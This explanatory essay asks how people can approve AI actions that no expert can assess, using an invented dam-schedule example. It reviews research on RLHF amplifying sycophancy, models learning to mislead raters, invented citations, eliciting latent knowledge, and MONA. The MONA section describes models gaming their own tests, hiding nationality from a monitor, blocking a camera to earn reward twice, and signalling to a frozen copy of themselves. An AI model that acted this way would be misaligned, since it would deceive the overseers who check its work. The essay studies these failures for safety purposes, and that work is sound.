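| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

As raters get worse, the schedule they choose has a higher score but a lower true value. A panel that knew how large its errors were could correct its expectations by dividing every score by ten, but the same schedule would still rank first. A wider search finds a better schedule in every row, but with poor raters, searching a million schedules instead of a thousand adds 0.5 to the true value and about 5 to the score.

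So far the chosen schedule has always been better than a random one, partly because the errors follow a bell curve, under which very large errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that the errors have a heavy tail, so that huge ones are rare but not negligible, with 1 in 100 exceeding 10, 1 in 1,000 exceeding 100, 1 in 10,000 exceeding 1,000, and so on. Among 1,000 schedules, the largest error will usually be above 100 and about twice the next largest. The true values nearly all lie between −3 and 3, so they barely affect which schedule comes top. The winner will be worth about 0.02 on average, hardly better than a random schedule, and a wider search will bring that average even closer to zero.

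If a rater slightly misjudges each of many small factors, her errors will probably follow a bell curve. Heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are more common than under a bell curve, seem more likely when she misunderstands what an action does, perhaps because she has never heard of the effect it relies on.

The calculation also assumed that errors are unrelated to true value, but in practice the two may be linked. A schedule that keeps the reservoirs fuller generates more electricity, which the panel can see, but puts more pressure on the dams, which the panel may underestimate. The schedules it overrates most would then tend to be the worst. If the errors are spread three times as widely as the true values and have a correlation of −0.5 with them, the winning schedule scores about 8.6 but is worth about −0.6, which is less than a schedule picked at random would be worth on average.

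Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's list that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learned to predict their answers perfectly would learn to predict the errors too.

### How training strengthens a flaw

Developers also use approval to change the system itself. They usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the system on scores from a "reward model" that predicts people's ratings. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

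Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this to work out when a flaw will spread. Their paper is about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorems apply to any flaw. A flaw becomes more common if the answers that have it carry more weight on average than the others. Suppose 20 per cent of a system's answers have the flaw. If those answers carry twice the weight of the others, the share rises to 33 per cent after training, and with ten times the weight it rises to 71 per cent. A flaw that never appears before training cannot spread this way.

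Because the weights grow exponentially, a few flawed answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many with low scores. A flaw that raters dislike on average may therefore still spread if training is strong enough. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for choosing the highest-scoring of several answers. In their experiments, reward models often scored sycophantic answers higher than corrections, and this gap predicted whether training would make a system more sycophantic.

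### Whether wrong answers become more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. They trained small language models to write programs and, with two different reward models, to answer questions about long passages. Human raters then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers already knew which answers were right.

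After training, raters approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers about passages and 14 points more of the programs, although the models were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model for passages, from 47 to 70 per cent with the other, and from 30 to 48 per cent for programs. The raters were not making less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

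The untrained models often contradicted themselves when defending a wrong answer, while the trained ones were consistent and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, so raters relied on a few tests of their own. One wrong program from a trained model passed every test its rater wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent, although its fault was easy to find.

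Two years later, this evidence looks weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiments with passages had serious faults. The software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model never saw the passage. The software had also cut off part of the task in about a third of the programming problems.

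Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full passages, and the model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human raters. They accept that training on approval gives systems an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how much ordinary training does so.

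The faults in Wen's experiment make it a poor guide to well-run training, but they also put the reward model in roughly the position of a judge who lacks the relevant knowledge. It could reward only how an answer sounded, much as an engineer would if she scored a plan that depends on an effect she has never heard of. The repaired version suggests that a system can learn to give correct answers when whatever scores it can tell which answers are correct.

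*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found similar effects by different methods. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers got the top rating for satisfaction, a rise of 48 per cent. On a benchmark about marketplaces, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, so a rater who checked each sentence for accuracy would not detect it.

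Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve openly available models, some untrained and others at different stages of training. Training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in trained models but generally not in untrained ones. A simple preference model based only on surface features, such as the number of citations, rated the trained models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time.

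Naboulsi predicted that training would increase invented citations most where inventing them was most tempting, but that did not happen. His answer to the question in his title is "possibly, but not proven". Training may just have made the models better at following instructions, including an instruction to give sources they did not have. Showing that the reward was responsible would require changing it during training and seeing whether the citations changed too.

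### Why no intent to deceive is needed

Even if a program had generated the 1,000 schedules by shuffling release times at random, with no information about the panel, the panel would probably have overrated the schedule it scored highest. Training repeats a similar selection many times, so a system can acquire misleading habits without representing anyone as a target.

This may make the problem harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write sabotaged programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues trained. That model may have had no internal sign of lying to find, although a detector can also fail on a new model for more ordinary reasons.

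A system that intended to deceive people could deliberately search for their blind spots. Yudkowsky and his critic Paul Christiano both take that possibility seriously, but the argument from selection does not depend on an intent to deceive.

### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky argues that people cannot inspect the actions of a system smarter than they are and tell whether the consequences will be good, because the system considers options that people do not and acts in a world that they only partly understand. He argues that any plan powerful enough to save the world would have to use something people do not know. He thinks that if people could foresee all the effects of a system's plans in some field, the system would be much weaker than they are in that field.

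Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, answered the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* and conceded a good deal. He doubts that there is any reward an arbitrarily capable system could safely optimise as hard as possible. He expects systems trained on human judgments to learn the raters' errors. He also thinks a system might tamper with the evidence in ways people would not recognise even after examining its proposals for a very long time, and that some bad actions might have no visible consequences for years.

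He rejected the claim that people could not check what such systems propose, since he thinks checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research. He also doubted that the systems would be so alien. They might understand things only slightly better than people do, or understand less and make up for it by working faster and more cheaply. They could then transform research, including research on how to supervise AI, well before their plans became as hard to understand as an air conditioner would be to someone in the thirteenth century. He expects the first such systems to learn skills from small tasks with quick results and combine them in large projects.

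Yudkowsky expects that using one system to check another will fail, because sufficiently advanced systems could make a deal with each other. Christiano replied that developers can keep selecting systems that raise convincing objections to other systems' proposals, without relying on what the systems want. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that this again selects for what convinces people. Christiano thought systems would become superhuman at research and persuasion at around the same time, with research slightly more likely to come first, partly because developers would train them mainly for research.

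Events since then fit the claim about timing fairly well. In 2026 AI systems beat champion debaters at changing people's minds, and within months other systems proved famous conjectures in ways no mathematician fully understood. Computers could check those proofs, but no such checker exists for decisions about a river basin. The proofs therefore support Christiano's claim about checking only for problems where people can state exactly what they want.

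The disagreement is largely about how the rater's error changes as systems improve. Christiano is most hopeful about training in which the source of the reward gets smarter alongside the system, which would amount to keeping the error's spread near 1 while the search widens. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the spread will grow, because a wider search reaches more actions that work through effects nobody knows about. If the system goes from considering 1,000 candidates to considering a million and the spread stays at 1, the true value of the chosen action rises from 2.3 to 3.4. If the spread instead grows from 1 to 3, the true value falls from 2.3 to 1.5, while the score the panel sees rises from 4.6 to 15.4.

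## Deciding whether to approve an action no human expert can assess

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much people will be able to check in general. The people who run a river basin have to decide whether to approve one schedule before that disagreement is settled. The easiest thing they can do is ask the system that proposed the schedule.

### Asking the system what it expects

If an AI system predicts that the gauge below a dam will read two metres on Friday, somebody can look on Friday, but if it says that the anchors under a spillway will hold for thirty years, nobody can check in time. Christiano calls a fact inaccessible when people cannot check it and a system trained on checkable facts would not report it without further training. A system may still use such facts internally, because they help it predict what people do check.

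Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences. Its predictor takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the security camera would show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions with the best-rated video. Many of these series are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

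The predictor could only get that video right if its calculations took the tampering into account, so it contains, in some form, the fact the owner needs. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers would train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered correctly in complicated ones.

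Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of events into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in the simple situations, where people believe the truth. But if the diamond is gone and the video makes it look safe, the direct translator would report that it is gone, and the human simulator would report that it is safe.

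Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 examples and get 50 wrong because a reflection on the glass always confuses them. The direct translator matches 9,950 of the labels, while a simulator that has learned about the reflection can match all 10,000.

Christiano and colleagues hoped in 2021 for significant progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a possible fix, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator uses only what a person could see, so its answers should vary less. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers that fit the video. Its answers would then vary a lot without revealing what happened to the diamond.

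Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the system's own model of the world makes it the most probable answer, whether or not it is true. They consider systems that would adapt perfectly to any change in their circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes that such a system can learn to predict, the system will copy the evaluator's judgment instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that rewards only behaviour may still produce a system that copies the evaluator's judgment.

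The second part describes what may happen but gives no probability. The proof also assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. If a system relied on a pattern in a dam's vibrations that people have no name for, it is unclear what an honest answer about the pattern would be.

The proof concerns training based only on behaviour, so one response is to look inside the system. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes, a simple statistical tool, recovered right answers from a model's internal activity when its output was wrong. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a second language model to take the first one's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language.

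So far these tools are not reliable enough to decide whether a schedule is safe. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence is almost no guide to whether its answer is right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that such tools often report their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's, and that they can pass the usual tests by reading the model's conversation. An oracle that reported its own knowledge would give the river authority a well-informed language model's view of dams, which the authority could get by asking such a model directly.

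*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) exposes a model to evaluators of differing quality during training, so that people can later ask for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. Nobody can supply examples from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model generalising correctly from the imperfect ones.

Asking the reporter is still worthwhile, because a warning is more informative than reassurance. Suppose the authority thinks a schedule is 90 per cent likely to be safe. It also thinks the reporter is equally likely to be a perfect direct translator or a human simulator, which will call the schedule safe because the experts see nothing wrong with it. If the answer is "safe", the probability that the schedule is safe rises only to about 95 per cent. If the answer is "unsafe", the reporter must be the translator, and the authority should reject the schedule.

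### Learning enough to judge

The authority's engineers could instead try to learn what the system has learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this in chess with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became better than any human by playing against itself.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that went with a planned series of moves, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept the concepts that another AI program could learn and use, then dropped about a quarter of those because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did. For each remaining concept, they found chess positions that illustrated it.

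Four grandmasters, all among the world's strongest players, each tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculated lines for those positions. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, most players would develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt the opponent into pushing a pawn. The push weakened the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could give up its queen several moves later. The grandmaster who saw this example had found none of AlphaZero's plans in the four positions for that concept, and afterwards found two in four new positions.

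The percentages are based on small numbers. Each grandmaster saw 12 or 16 puzzles in each of the three stages, and the four improved by 5, 3, 2 and 1 puzzles. No comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain could come from practice or from easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues say that difficulty may have varied. They also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

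The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so it measured whether people could learn to agree with the program. That is a good measure in chess, where the program's results show that its moves are usually excellent. Engineers who studied a few dozen of the river system's schedules might learn to predict the next one, but they would learn this equally well if the schedules were slowly damaging the dams. Before relying on what they had learned, they would need to connect it to something they could test, such as how much silt a release carries away.

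Schut and colleagues also selected concepts for being teachable, so their result does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Approval is hardest when an action depends on concepts that people cannot learn.

### Consulting advisers who may be lying

An authority that cannot learn enough to assess an action could consult other powerful systems, either in a debate or by asking each for advice, but it would not know which to trust. In 2023, users of LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI safety, tried out this situation with chess. *Deception Chess* describes the first game.

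The player, Alex, had three advisers, all better at chess than he was. One was honest and the other two were trying to make him lose, and only the advisers knew their own roles. Ideally his opponent would have been someone who usually beat him but usually lost to the advisers. The organiser, who was also the honest adviser, could not find one because the gap in skill between Alex and the advisers was too small, so he settled for the chess program Komodo. His very rough estimates on the American rating scale were 800 to 900 for Alex, 1500 to 1600 for the strongest adviser and 1200 to 1300 for Komodo.

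Alex won, and the advice probably helped, since a player rated 400 points below his opponent can expect about 9 per cent of the available points under the usual rating formula. But when he had to say who had been honest, he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that it was one of the liars.

That liar had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him. The program played so badly that the game was over before he got the chance. At one point the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move, and the liar made up a warning that the opponent could trap the queen. Alex believed him. Computer analysis later showed that the warning was correct, so the liar had saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, and everyone found the idea suspicious.

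Alex said he concentrated on judging the moves, not the advisers. He could often recognise a good move he would not have thought of, and he avoided risky positions even when the advisers strongly recommended them. This is mild evidence for Leike's view that checking is easier than producing. It comes from one game between people of fairly similar strength, and the organiser ran no more than two games.

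Alex also treated agreement among all three advisers as strong evidence for a plan. If at least one adviser is honest and competent, a plan they all support has that adviser's support, and the judge does not have to work out who it is. But if the judge requires unanimity, a single liar can block any good plan by objecting to it. Alex also knew that one of his advisers was honest, whereas an authority that consults three AI systems has no such guarantee, particularly if the systems are copies of one model or were trained on similar human ratings.

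### Approving only what people can foresee

The authority could also refuse any action unless people can see beforehand why it would help. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds this rule into training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose each action for the total reward that follows over many steps, so it can learn to take a harmless-looking step because it makes a high score possible later. Under MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), each action earns only its immediate reward plus a score from an overseer, who predicts how useful the action will be. Later results do not affect the reward.

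They compared the two methods on three tasks:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training it wrote tests that were correct but trivial, and then poor programs that passed. With MONA it got lower scores in training but did better on proper tests that it had not written.
- A model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that using nationality would improve the score. With ordinary training, the model hid it in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found nothing. With MONA the decisions did not depend on nationality.
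- In a simple grid world, a program had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long planning horizon it used one box to block the camera, then collected the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in one box and stopped.

The rule stopped working when the overseer's score depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy.

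MONA also does not prevent a single action from fooling the overseer. The programming model could still have written code that listed the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough that people can evaluate them and no single step could cause unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable system.

The drawback is that the system also will not learn good actions that people cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for a system trained this way to find AlphaGo's move 37. They did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose mistakes they thought people could mostly still detect and correct.

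The invented calculation about choosing schedules by approval gives a rough idea of when it is worth considering only the actions experts can understand. Suppose the engineers can understand only 100 of the 1,000 schedules. The best of those is worth about 2.5 on average. If the engineers choose among those 100 and their errors are as widely spread as the true values, they will choose one worth about 1.8 on average. If they choose among all 1,000 and their errors are three times as widely spread as the true values, they will choose one worth about 1.0.

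In this example, they do better to consider only the schedules they understand, unless the spread of their errors on the full set is less than about one and a half times the spread of the true values. This assumes that the schedules they understand are as good on average as the rest. If the best ideas are mostly ones that people have missed, they lose more by restricting their choice.

### Trying it in small stages

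Even if nobody can predict what a schedule will do, the authority could try it at one dam, watch for a while, and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. This option requires the least understanding. A trial works well for a program that sorts records, because somebody can see the result at once and restore the old file.

Expanding an action in stages does not protect against harm that appears slowly. Suppose an authority tries a new schedule at one of its 16 dams and doubles the number of dams using it every three months, so that all 16 are using it after a year. If the schedule kills young salmon, the first clear sign might come four years after the start, when too few adults return to spawn. By then every dam will have been harming the fish for at least three years. The authority would have to leave more time between stages than the harm takes to appear. It cannot know how long that is for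 a harm nobody has thought of, as was once the case with the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer.

Some harm appears only at a larger scale. If a river floods a town only when five or more dams release water at once, trials with one, two and four dams would cause no flood, but expanding to eight could.

The trial may also measure the wrong thing. The cameras in the vault and the grid world both showed a good result because the actions had interfered with what people were watching. A schedule could do this without anyone intending it. If the system had searched for schedules that kept every gauge within its normal range, it might have found one that shifted the stress to places without gauges. The authority should probably include measurements the system has never had access to, such as a diver's inspection. Christiano and colleagues accept that many independent sensors help,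 but would not rely on them, since a powerful enough search might find a way around them all.

Farquhar and colleagues' result about approval suggests that the authority should use the trial only to decide whether to continue, so that the trial's measurements keep some of their value as a check. If the authority also trains the system on the results, the system will learn to produce schedules that do well in trials, including any whose damage the trials miss.

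Stages also have to be reversible. The authority can return to the old schedule in an hour, but that won't put back a slab that has lifted. Farquhar and colleagues mention related precautions, such as letting a system manage a data centre only within safe limits, or preventing a system that uses a computer from permanently deleting files. These limits work when people know which actions are dangerous, but in the river basin nobody can tell which ones are.

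### Declining

If none of this gives the authority enough confidence, it can refuse. Irving and Askell are hopeful about this option in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, because an AI system does not need to answer every question if it can recognise what it does not know and choose actions that turn out well however the uncertainty is resolved. When there is no such action, people can usually delay, gather data and deliberate. Irving and Askell admit that some decisions cannot wait, such as whether a driver whose brakes have failed should swerve left or right. But they think that over the long term people can usually choose inaction. It may not be the best choice, but they hope it is safe, since it leaves people where they would be without powerful AI.

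A calculation with invented figures shows why this is often sensible. Suppose the new schedule would earn an extra £20 million a year, and a dam failure would cost £4 billion. The expected loss exceeds the gain if the schedule raises the yearly chance of failure by more than half a percentage point. Experts who cannot assess the schedule would struggle to say whether it adds a tenth of a point or a whole one.

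But the same calculation can favour approval. If the old schedule already carries a 2 per cent yearly chance of failure and the new one might halve it, declining is the riskier choice unless the authority has good reason to doubt the new one. The same applies to a patient with a fatal illness when an AI system proposes a treatment that no doctor understands. People are most likely to want a powerful system's help when their situation is unstable, which is also when inaction is least safe.

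A single refusal may do little harm, but an authority that rejects everything it does not understand gives up every benefit that depends on knowledge people lack. Those benefits might eventually include most of what advanced systems can offer.

Even if one organization declines to approve such an action, others may not. Christiano and colleagues considered avoiding systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results, but worried that such systems might be very effective, giving someone strong incentives to build and use them despite the risks. A river authority can refuse a schedule without much pressure from rivals, but refusing may be much harder for a company or army whose rivals accept such advice.

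Delaying whenever there is doubt also rewards anyone who benefits from delay. An opponent of the schedule could get his way just by raising objections that nobody could answer, a tactic that campaigns against established science have used for decades. An obfuscated argument would have the same effect. The authority would therefore need to ask who gains from its refusal as well as who gains from its approval.

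Finally, refusal becomes a worse fallback as approved proposals accumulate, because it can be unclear what counts as doing nothing. Once all 16 dams have run on the system's schedules for ten years, returning to manual control is a major change. The engineers who knew the old schedule may have retired, and the river's banks and fish will have adjusted to the new one.

### One invented proposal

In this invented example, the authority's system proposes in March that all 16 dams release water at night in forty-minute pulses. It predicts this would generate 6 per cent more electricity and reduce the risk of flooding in autumn. The authority's specialists know of no reason why pulses would be better than a steady flow.

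The authority asks what readings to expect at forty gauges and whether the pulses will damage the dams, the fish or the farms. The system lists the readings and predicts no damage. The authority keeps the list for later and treats the reassurance as weak evidence.

Its engineers then spend a month studying pulses the system has designed for other rivers. They work out that a pulse can clear silt from in front of a dam's outlet gates, and confirm this in a test tank. Ten of the dams have a silt problem. At the other six, the engineers learn to guess how long a pulse the system will choose, but they still cannot say what the pulse is for.

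Three AI systems from different companies support the pulses at the ten silted dams. One of them opposes pulses at the other six dams because repeated pulses might loosen the floor slabs. The authority does not know whether this objection is right, or whether that system is more reliable than the other two. It decides to consider only the ten dams, where its own engineers can explain the benefit, and only flows that those dams have carried before.

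The authority starts with a single dam above an empty valley. The engineers know that silt could bury the gravel where salmon lay their eggs, so they wait until the following spring and count the young fish before adding a second dam. They also fit strain gauges to the floor slabs without connecting them to the system. The trial cannot rule out damage that takes ten years to appear, so the authority keeps the number of dams small for as long as it can.

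The other six dams stay on the old schedule, which loses some electricity. Then in September forecasters warn of a flood in three weeks. The old schedule is no longer safe, because it would leave the reservoirs too full to absorb the flood, and there is no time for a trial. The system recommends pulses at all 16 dams. The engineers calculate that a steady release, started that night, would make enough room. The authority chooses the steady release because the engineers understand what it does, even though it would waste more water than the pulses.
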